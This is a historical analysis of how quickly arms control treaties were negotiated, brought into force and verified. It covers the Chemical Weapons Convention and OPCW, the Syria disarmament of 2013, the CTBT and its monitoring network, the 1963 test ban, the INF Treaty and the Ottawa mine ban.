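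The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) lists what the commission had done after sixteen sessions. It had written model agreements and inspection procedures, drawn up rules to protect confidential information, and bought about 15,000 pieces of equipment after checking them against government-approved specifications. A laboratory opened near The Hague in September 1996. The commission worked by consensus, as the negotiators had, and passed on to the parties a long list of issues it had failed to agree on.

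Member states did not want to pay for an inspectorate that might have nothing to do, so the commission split its budget in two. The first part paid for 123 staff and the preparatory work. The second, which covered another 106 posts and the final preparations, became available only when the 65th state ratified. Preparations then moved quickly. In January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors started their course, and 138 inspectors were employed by the end of May (Leklem 1997, *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*). The parties' first conference opened on 6 May and in under three weeks approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already made for them.

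The first inspection began on 1 June 1997 at Tooele in Utah, where the United States was already destroying chemical weapons. American officials had invited other governments there in 1983 to see how inspectors could verify destruction, but the Soviet Union had declined. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997) reported 115 inspections and visits in 21 countries by late November. The convention required a first inspection of every declared weapons site within six months. The Director-General called this target extremely onerous but said his staff had largely met it.

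The build-up time therefore depends heavily on the starting point. The first inspection came four years and almost four months after the commission's first session, and seven months after the 65th ratification, when money for the final phase became available. The seven-month build-up relied on years of earlier work on procedures and equipment, but it suggests that hiring and training inspectors did not take most of the time.

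Governments were slower than the inspectors. Each party had 30 days to declare its weapons and relevant industry, but only 36% of those that owed a declaration in the first month sent one on time, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). By the end of the year, about 70% of all parties had sent declarations, many of them incomplete. After a year, most parties, including the United States, still had not met all their reporting duties. Planners had assumed that three states would admit to having chemical weapons, but even before Russia joined, eight had declared either weapons or former production plants.

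Negotiators found it hard to agree on challenge inspections, but the OPCW received no request for one in the convention's first 25 years. Some diplomats think the threat of an inspection has been enough. Others suspect that governments fear accusing another state and being proved wrong, or being challenged in return.

### Destroying the weapons took 26 years

OPCW inspectors could watch the destruction of chemical weapons within weeks of the convention's entry into force, but the destruction was much slower. The convention gave states ten years, until 29 April 2007, to destroy all their chemical weapons. In 1997 American officials expected to finish between 2005 and 2007, but in that first year the United States destroyed 735 tonnes under inspection, about 2% of its stock.

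Nerve agents and mustard gas are dangerous to move and to burn, so both large owners had to build special plants near their stockpiles. In the United States, nearby residents fought plans for incinerators, and Congress made the army develop other methods for two sites. Russia lacked the money and relied partly on foreign help. Von Wagner had expected such trouble. His draft kept the ten-year deadline but allowed the parties to extend it, under conditions that he hoped would make an extension "unlikely but not entirely impossible".

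In 2006 the parties gave Russia and the United States until 29 April 2012, the latest date that the convention permits. When neither country was clearly going to meet that deadline, the parties let them continue but required closer reporting. In September 2017 Russia announced that it had finished. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than 26 years after the convention entered into force and 16 years after the original deadline. That completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which came to 72,304 tonnes according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates.

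For the speed objection, 1997 matters more than 2023, because from 1997 other governments had independent evidence of what the United States still held and how much it had destroyed. They had the same evidence about Russia soon after it joined.

### Syria, August to October 2013

The convention's fastest success came sixteen years after it entered into force, in a country that had refused to join. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to bomb it. On 9 September the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over all its chemical weapons within a week, but added that it was not about to do so. Russia took up the idea within hours, and Syria agreed.

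| Date in 2013 | Event | Days since the Ghouta attack |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | The United States and Russia agree on a plan in Geneva; Syria deposits its accession to the convention | 24 |
| 21 September | The OPCW has Syria's first list of its weapons | 31 |
| 27 September | The OPCW's Executive Council sets a timetable; hours later, the UN Security Council makes it binding | 37 |
| 1 October | Inspectors arrive in Damascus | 41 |
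| 6 October | Destruction of equipment begins | 46 |
| 14 October | The convention enters into force for Syria | 54 |
| 31 October | The OPCW announces that Syria's declared production equipment is unusable | 71 |

A state that joins the convention late becomes bound by it on the 30th day after it deposits its accession. Syria declared on 14 September that it would apply the convention provisionally in the meantime. Inspectors could therefore enter the country under the convention's rules 13 days before the convention formally took effect there.

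The Executive Council's decision of 27 September was much stricter than the convention's ordinary rules. Inspections had to start by 1 October. Syria had to disable all its equipment for producing chemical weapons and filling munitions by 1 November, and eliminate its entire stockpile by mid-2014. It also had to admit inspectors to any site that another party named, unless the OPCW's Director-General thought the request unwarranted. This gave the OPCW much of the power of a challenge inspection without the usual procedure. The Security Council unanimously backed the decision in Resolution 2118.

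Syrian workers then broke up the equipment with cutting torches and grinders while the inspectors watched. The work met the November deadline with a day to spare. By then the inspectors had been to 21 of the 23 declared sites, and had judged the other two too dangerous to visit because of the war. Removing the chemicals took longer. The last of some 1,300 tonnes left the country on 23 June 2014. Most of it was destroyed on an American ship and in foreign plants, and the OPCW reported in January 2016 that none of the declared stock remained.

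Those 71 days don't show how long it takes to make and verify a treaty, because the text was already twenty-one years old and the OPCW had trained inspectors it could send at four days' notice. Syria was also acting under the threat of air strikes, and its main ally supported the plan.

The inspectors could only confirm the destruction of what Syria had declared or others had found. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to look into gaps in the declaration, which Syria later amended many times. Inspectors found traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at a military research site where the government had declared neither. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Walker describes Syria's repeated use of chemical weapons, and Russia's efforts to shield it, as an existential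 threat to the convention.

The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, seven and a half years after it joined. Inspectors got wider access only after President Assad's government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites that Syria had not declared might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme.

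## The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: monitored for decades, not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including those for civilian purposes such as excavation. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and 188 states have signed it. It has never entered into force, because all 44 states listed in the treaty must ratify it first and nine of those ratifications are missing. Its preparatory commission has nevertheless built most of a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

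### The seismologists who started in 1976

Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. For most of the next forty years, governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a halt. Explosions in the air or under water are fairly easy to detect, and a 1963 treaty banned them, but an underground explosion sends out vibrations that can look like a small earthquake. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian seismologist who worked on the problem from the 1970s, describes a 1958 conference in Geneva where the British proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts. Nobody built the network, and even with it, some events could have been explained only by an inspection. The Soviet Union expected about 20 of these a year and the United States about 100.

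After another meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. Sweden proposed a standing group, and on 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament forum created the Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists. The group had to specify the stations, communication links and data centres that a monitoring system would need, but it had no power to negotiate. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a paper by the British non-profit VERTIC, says there was little or no political appetite for a test ban when the group began. That is slightly too strong, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a ban from 1977 to 1980. The group continued its work after those talks failed.

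It ran three global trials. In 1984 the stations mainly exchanged short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and size, over links that weather services used. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, which experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington, analysed. The third trial began on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and tested a prototype of a single data centre. The trial's planned network had 58 primary seismic stations and 93 auxiliary ones.

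The group had by then existed for more than eighteen years, but it probably saved the negotiators much less time than that, because its members met for only a few weeks a year and spent part of the period waiting for computers and communications to improve. The intervals between the trials, seven years and then four, are a better guide to the time saved. Negotiators who started from nothing in 1994 would probably have needed at least one round of design and testing before they could trust a system, so a saving of four to seven years seems plausible. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1996), who had been the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty, largely because of the group's work.

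### Two years and eight months of talks

The Conference on Disarmament set up a body on a test ban in 1982, but UNODA's *History of the Treaty* says that disagreement over its mandate blocked progress for years. The Soviet Union, France and the United States suspended their tests in 1991 and 1992. The Conference agreed to negotiate in August 1993, and talks opened in January 1994. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican diplomat who first chaired the talks, tried and failed to finish before a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in April 1995. The General Assembly then called for a treaty to be completed in 1996, but that January the draft still contained 1,200 brackets around disputed wording.

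*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a disarmament campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, explains how the main disputes ended. Some nuclear powers had wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests. In 1995 France and the United States accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. In June 1996 China dropped its demand for an exception for peaceful explosions. Meanwhile, France and China kept testing. The Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, complained that they were using the time to complete new weapon designs and gather data for computer simulations.

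The most difficult dispute was over the conditions for entry into force. After two and a half years, the delegations had done little more than identify the options.

### Why the treaty needs 44 named states

Many delegations wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Australia suggested 60 and Japan 30. Britain, Russia and China insisted that it must not take effect without the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (themselves, France and the United States) and India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT and able to make nuclear weapons. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a set number would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join. There were also regional rivalries. China did not want to give up testing while India remained free to catch up, and Egypt wanted to be sure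 that the treaty would bind Israel.

Naming the eight states was awkward because it might seem to recognise India, Israel and Pakistan as nuclear powers. Delegations therefore looked for a neutral criterion that would include all eight. In a draft of 28 May 1996, the new chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, listed the 37 states that were due to host a primary seismic station or a laboratory for the monitoring network. He later said he had meant the list as a placeholder. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the network. At a meeting that evening, Weston reportedly described India as "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose answered that India was no longer a colony.

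Two days later, Ramaker replaced the list with the one now in the treaty. It names the 44 states that took part in the Conference as members on 18 June 1996 and, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, had nuclear power or research reactors.

The negotiators had alternatives. The United States had suggested that a conference of the states that had ratified could waive the condition after two years, if all five nuclear powers were among them. Austria had proposed letting those states apply the treaty provisionally. On 20 June Ramaker proposed that 75 ratifications could be enough after five years. Britain, China, Russia and Pakistan rejected his plan. At the end of June, President Clinton persuaded the British prime minister, John Major, to be more flexible, but Weston's new instructions arrived too late. The treaty provides only for conferences where the states that have ratified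 discuss how to persuade the others.

According to Johnson, a former American official remembered a Russian memo from that summer suggesting that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to other countries. If the memo existed, Russia was willing to go ahead without India, and Ramaker gave in to a demand that Russia would have dropped.

India had already warned that it would not accept limits on its capability unless the nuclear powers agreed to eliminate their weapons. In August it vetoed the text and then, with Iran's support, stopped the Conference from sending the General Assembly even a report without the text. On 22 August, moments before the final meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador was giving a speech of thanks when he asked for the draft treaty to be issued as an official Conference document. The president recorded the decision before anyone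 could object. Australia took the document to New York, and on 10 September the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it.

Getting around India's veto took 19 days. Negotiations took two years and eight months from January 1994, or just over three years counting from the mandate. The treaty still needed India's ratification to enter into force, and Ghose told the Assembly that her country would never sign while the text contained that condition.

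### The American and Russian decisions

The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and President Clinton was the first to sign. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against; ratification needed 67. ADST (2016), which publishes interviews with American diplomats, calls it the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles. According to Corden, senators doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them and that monitors would catch a state that cheated. The doubt about monitoring was easier to hold in 1999, when the network was at an early stage. President George W. Bush did not ask the Senate to vote again. President Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification, but the Senate never held another vote.

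Senators faced no deadline like the one that had helped win approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Their rejection kept the treaty from entering into force for anyone, so the United States lost no seat or influence by staying out. Johnson uses the chemical weapons vote to argue that a flexible condition can speed up ratification more than a strict one.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking the ratification, a step he presented as matching the American position. Russia is still a signatory and has kept its monitoring stations running.

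According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia, which revoked its ratification, is the ninth holdout. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were also missing at the end of 2008. Indonesia's ratification in 2012 reduced that number to eight, and Russia's revocation returned it to nine. Total ratifications have risen from 148 at the end of 2008 to 179, the most recent being Tonga's in the summer of 2026.

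A rule like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, requiring any 65 ratifications, would have brought the treaty into force well before 2008, though it might not have bound the United States, China or India at first. Some of them might have joined later, as China and France did with the NPT in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. Weston's argument had some merit, because a treaty without the main nuclear states would have been much weaker, but the strict condition has not brought them in either.

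### Building the monitoring system without a treaty in force

The signatories created the preparatory commission, known as the CTBTO, in November 1996. Its secretariat started work in Vienna in March 1997 with nine people and almost no furniture. In a CTBTO anniversary book, Tibor Tóth recalls preparing the first budget with his computer on a cardboard box. At the time he was also chairing the biological weapons talks, which later failed. He became head of the CTBTO in 2005.

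The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 337 facilities, which use four technologies.

| Technology | What it detects | Planned facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 stations |
| Infrasound | Pressure waves in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 stations |
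| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 stations and 16 laboratories |

Analysts can locate an event by comparing when its signal reaches different seismic stations, and the shape of the signal helps them tell an explosion from an earthquake. Vibrations alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, but radioactive material can, if any escapes and the wind carries it to a station. Some of the network's stations can detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak out even from a deep underground test.

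The negotiators had agreed on most of this design with little difficulty. China wanted to add satellites and sensors for electromagnetic pulses and to leave out infrasound, but it had little support beyond Pakistan. The negotiators also disagreed about how much the data centre in Vienna should analyse. The United States wanted it to publish a list of events and leave the interpretation to governments, while developing countries feared that they would be unable to interpret the raw data.

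According to North and Stead, the centre took over on 20 February 2000 from the prototype that had run throughout the experts' third trial. In five years, the prototype had collected data from more than 200 facilities. The commission therefore inherited a working system, but it still had to build or upgrade the permanent stations, many of them in remote places. Tóth counted 80 monitoring stations in 2005 and, some years later, 300 facilities, about 89% of the planned total. He also wrote that the system was 60% complete when North Korea first tested a bomb in October 2006, which is hard to reconcile with 80 stations a year earlier. The 2005 count may include only certified stations, which the organisation has checked against its technical requirements.

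The network cost about a billion dollars to build, and the organisation's annual budget is roughly $130 million. Signatories pay for it, including several that have not ratified the treaty. The United States has been the largest contributor for most of that time.

The monitoring network took eight years to reach 80 stations, compared with the seven months in which the chemical weapons inspectorate completed its final preparations. Work continued even though the treaty had not entered into force, and governments had useful data long before the network was finished. Like the biological weapons ban, this case counts against the speed objection's third premise.

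North Korea's tests gave the first real evidence of how well the system worked. Twenty stations detected the first explosion, although it was very small. The magnitudes below are the network's, and the yields are approximate ranges from outside estimates, in thousands of tonnes of TNT. The estimates vary because how much an explosion of a given size shakes the ground depends on its depth and the surrounding rock.

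| Test | Seismic magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 2–5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 6–16 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 7–16 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 10–25 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 100–250 |

Proving that the explosions were nuclear was harder. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon that matched a release from North Korea. The network found no such trace in 2009. In 2013, a station in Japan detected radioactive gas 55 days after the test. North Korea had announced all these tests, so doubts about whether they were nuclear mattered less than they would if a government denied testing.

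### What inspectors could do

The treaty lets a party request an on-site inspection when the sensors detect something suspicious. Inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, signs of drilling or a collapsed cavity. During the talks, China made its support depend on the conditions for approving an inspection. In August 1996 the United States agreed that each request would need 30 of the 51 votes in the treaty's Executive Council. The commission has written procedures, bought equipment and rehearsed inspections in Kazakhstan and Jordan. But until the treaty enters into force, there is no Executive Council to approve an inspection and no state has to admit the inspectors.

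In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very low-yield nuclear test at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. Data from the monitoring system and other civilian seismic networks are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the text of a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association. Seismic stations may miss a very low-yield explosion, or their data may not distinguish it from an earthquake or a blast of ordinary explosives. Inspectors might have found out more if they had gone to Lop Nur soon after the event. In 2005 campaigners proposed that the nuclear powers take voluntary steps at their test sites to show they were complying, but some governments called this premature.

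The sensors are much better at detecting larger explosions. Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation, says any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it and that everyone would know if it did. The first claim may be too strong, since a country can build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima.

### The testing moratoria

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. There have been fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). India and Pakistan conducted the others in 1998.

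The treaty is only one reason nuclear testing has largely stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the talks began, and their restraint helped make the treaty possible. After the Senate rejected the treaty, Clinton promised to continue the American moratorium, and the United States has kept to it under every president since. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, although neither has signed. The established nuclear powers also had less need to test because they had data from earlier explosions and could use computer simulations.

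China is the clearest case of a government that stopped testing because of the treaty. Its ambassador had said it would stop once the treaty was in force, and other delegations feared it would keep testing throughout ratification. On 29 July 1996, the day the Conference reconvened to finish the text, China carried out its 45th test and announced that a moratorium would begin the next day. France had held its last test that January, after accepting a complete ban. Both might have stopped anyway once they had the data they wanted, but the approaching treaty gave them a deadline.

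The treaty has probably also discouraged governments from resuming nuclear tests. Signatories have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose, and a government considering a test of any size must expect the monitoring network to detect it. These pressures had little effect on North Korea, which had not signed and was already under heavy sanctions.

At the end of 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, and said that he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". The United States had not resumed testing by 9 October 2026, when Kimball said that no independent source had confirmed the accusations. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has said that his country would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Floyd has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify the treaty together,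 so that none of them has to go first. Six of the 44 required states would still not have ratified it.

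## Treaties concluded quickly: the 1963 test ban, the INF Treaty, land mines and cluster munitions

The 1963 test ban took 87 days from the opening of talks to entry into force, while the broader comprehensive test ban has still not entered into force after thirty years. The 1963 treaty and three others, on nuclear missiles, land mines and cluster munitions, are the best historical evidence against the speed objection's fourth premise, that nothing can shorten the process enough. The four treaties were fast at different stages, and governments gave something up in each case.

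| Treaty | Negotiating time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 21 days (15 July to 5 August 1963) | 66 days (5 August to 10 October 1963) |
| INF Treaty | 6 years (30 November 1981 to 8 December 1987) | 176 days (8 December 1987 to 1 June 1988) |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 7 months (12 February to 18 September 1997) | 15 months (3 December 1997 to 1 March 1999) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 15 months (22 February 2007 to 30 May 2008) | 20 months (3 December 2008 to 1 August 2010) |

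For the 1963 test ban, the table counts only the final round of talks. For the land mine and cluster munitions treaties, it counts from the first international meeting on the treaty's content. The closing conference took 17 days for land mines and 11 days for cluster munitions.

### The 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the text on 25 July. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. It entered into force on 10 October, when the three governments deposited their ratifications.

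The ten days of talks in Moscow followed eight years of failed efforts to ban testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, was almost twice as powerful as expected, and the fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Public alarm about fallout grew from then on, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department history. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed an end to testing as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* treats this and the other proposals of the early 1950s mainly as propaganda.

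Serious talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the three countries stopped testing for nearly three years. The treaty took four years and nine months to negotiate from that date. The main dispute was about inspections. The United States wanted inspectors to be able to visit the site of any tremor that might have been an underground test. The Soviet government thought the inspectors would spy, and wanted to agree on a treaty before discussing how to verify it. The talks collapsed in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and stalled again in 1961. Many American officers also opposed a ban. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered the military telling him that the Soviets might cheat by testing behind the moon.

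In September 1961, almost two years before the test ban treaty, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed avoiding the dispute by banning only tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just resumed atmospheric tests and rejected the proposal. In 1962 the four nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, a record.

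The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more anxious to reduce tension. In December Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections, but the United States wanted more. On 2 July 1963 he withdrew the offer and said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, still had instructions to seek the widest ban he could get. At their first meeting Khrushchev refused even one inspection and dismissed American assurances about spying.

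Once the negotiators had left out underground tests, they had little else to argue about. The 1963 test ban needed no inspectors or new organisation, and the build-up time was close to zero because the parties could rely on their own detection equipment.

In return for a quick agreement, the parties to the 1963 test ban let testing continue underground for another three decades. Kennedy won the grudging support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese point out that public pressure for a complete ban dropped sharply along with radioactive fallout. France and China did not join the treaty, and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. In 1988 Mexico and five other states proposed extending the treaty to underground tests. Amendments need the consent of all three original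 parties, and at a conference in January 1991 the United States made clear that it would block this one.

The partial test ban may have delayed a complete one, but in 1963 the alternative was most likely no treaty at all. That summer the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and the United States would not accept a complete ban without them.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took a long time to negotiate but was put into practice quickly. American and Soviet delegations began talks in Geneva on 30 November 1981. President Reagan had offered to cancel the upcoming deployment of American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused to give up missiles it already had in exchange for the cancellation of missiles that had not yet arrived. When the American missiles began to reach Europe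 in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he tied any agreement on these missiles to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987, and the two leaders signed the treaty just over nine months later. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which was close to what Reagan had proposed in 1981.

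The American military began planning the inspections on 1 December 1987, a week before the signing. The chronology published by the Federation of American Scientists shows how much of the work came before entry into force:

| Date in 1988 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Reagan orders the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency |
| 25 January | He submits the treaty to the Senate |
| 8 February | The agency's first 40 staff start work |
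| 9–12 March | American and Soviet officials hold technical talks in Moscow |
| 15 April | The agency begins full-scale mock inspections at 31 American sites |
| 27 May | The Senate approves the treaty by 93 votes to 5 |
| 1 June | The treaty enters into force |
| 1 July | The first inspectors arrive |
| 29 August | Both sides finish checking the initial declarations |

Officials expected INF Treaty inspections to require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. They quickly found the first staff in other parts of the government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the early inspectors and escorts included Russian linguists, former military attachés in Moscow, officers from units that operated the banned missiles, and a few people who had helped with the negotiations. They worked at first in temporary offices in Washington.

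The early start also gave both governments time to correct mistakes. In May their foreign ministers had to settle several disputes about how to carry out the treaty, and officials exchanged corrected figures for site locations and missile dimensions.

The first inspections took place less than seven months after the INF Treaty was signed. By the end of August American inspectors had carried out 133 inspections and Soviet inspectors 31. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, but the X-ray scanner at the Soviet plant, in Votkinsk, did not start operating until March 1990. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had eliminated all 2,692 missiles covered by the treaty, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

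Setting up inspections for the INF Treaty was easier than building the chemical weapons inspectorate. Only two countries had to agree on procedures, the missiles were large, and the sites were on an agreed list. A complete ban was also simpler to inspect than a numerical limit would have been, because a single missile found after the final deadline was enough to prove a violation.

The treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and it let both sides keep the nuclear warheads they removed from the missiles. It bound no other country with such weapons. It allowed inspections for only 13 years, so the United States no longer had the right to send inspectors when the Obama administration accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. American officials also complained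 that China, which was never a party, was building large numbers of the missiles the treaty banned.

### The Ottawa Process on land mines

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate, finished revising its rules on mines. More than 40 governments already wanted to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. But the parties made decisions by consensus, and the new rules fell far short of a ban.

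Canada invited the governments that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa that October. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. According to the Acronym Institute, he later told a conference that he had been "unsure of the results". *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) estimates that only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban when Axworthy spoke. Maslen and Herby were in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) delegation at the negotiations.

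| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October 1996 | Axworthy sets the deadline |
| 12–14 February 1997 | 111 governments discuss an Austrian draft in Vienna |
| 24–25 April 1997 | 121 governments discuss verification in Bonn |
| 24–27 June 1997 | 97 governments sign a declaration in Brussels supporting a ban |
| 1–18 September 1997 | A conference in Oslo negotiates and adopts the treaty |
| 3–4 December 1997 | 122 states sign it in Ottawa |
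| 1 March 1999 | It enters into force |

The deadline forced governments to work on a text immediately. Austria circulated its first draft within weeks of the Ottawa meeting, borrowing from the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It then revised the draft after each round of comments.

The Brussels declaration called for a comprehensive ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines, and repeated Axworthy's deadline. Only states that supported it could take part fully in the Oslo conference. Others could attend as observers, without a vote. The full participants could still disagree about definitions and deadlines, but they had all accepted that the treaty would be a ban.

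The conference's rules also allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if consensus proved impossible. The delegates adopted those rules by consensus, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that they never voted. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, could side with the majority because everyone knew how a vote would turn out.

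In August 1997 the United States announced that it would take part fully in the land mine negotiations. It then asked for an exception for mines in Korea, permission to keep a weapon that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and a right to withdraw if attacked. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of these demands. African states, about a third of the 90 full participants, opposed any exceptions and had enough votes to deny the American proposals a two-thirds majority. The United States pulled out on the last working day rather than lose a vote. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked any treaty that lacked its exceptions.

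The land mine treaty needed ratification by 40 states to take effect. Some delegations had wanted more, because giving up mines affected their security. The ICRC pointed out that the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of people in war had needed only two. When ratifying, governments could also agree to apply the main prohibitions at once, before the treaty took effect. By the end of April 1998, only Mauritius and Switzerland had done so.

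#### Weak verification and powerful absentees

The negotiators disagreed more about verification than about most other subjects. Germany wanted something close to the inspections in disarmament treaties. Mexico at first opposed them completely, partly because it considered them impractical. A diplomat quoted by Velin explained that mines were so hard to check because a country can make them without large factories, smuggle them easily and hide them much more easily than a nuclear missile. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible but asked governments not to let the subject delay the ban.

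The treaty therefore has no inspectorate. Each party reports every year on its own stocks, minefields and progress in destroying mines. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation, which is due within 28 days, and then take the matter to a meeting of the parties. A majority there can send a fact-finding mission for up to two weeks. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, needs no vote in favour. Campaigners partly make up for the lack of inspectors by publishing Landmine Monitor, an annual report on who makes and uses mines.

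China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, the United States, both Koreas and others never joined the land mine treaty. Even so, the number of people killed or injured by mines worldwide fell from about 25,000 in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026), a Deutsche Welle article. The treaty contributed to the decline, as did mine clearance and the end of several wars. Casualties have since risen. Landmine Monitor counted at least 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, though this figure also includes casualties from other explosives left over from wars.

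#### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five countries left the anti-personnel mine ban treaty in the winter of 2025–26, the first to do so, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December, Finland on 10 January and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia and cited the threat it poses. ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026) reports that Poland announced plans to acquire 14.7 million anti-personnel mines days after leaving, and that Finland intends to start producing them in 2027.

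The withdrawal rules may have encouraged them to leave early. In 1997 some delegations wanted to forbid withdrawal, fearing that governments would withdraw in wartime, when the ban mattered most. The compromise lets a party leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that fears an invasion and wants to keep the option of using mines therefore has to leave while still at peace.

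Ukraine's withdrawal could not take effect while it is at war, so it says instead that it has suspended the treaty until the war ends. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt told Deutsche Welle that the European withdrawals set a dangerous precedent, since other parties could make the same choice in a crisis.

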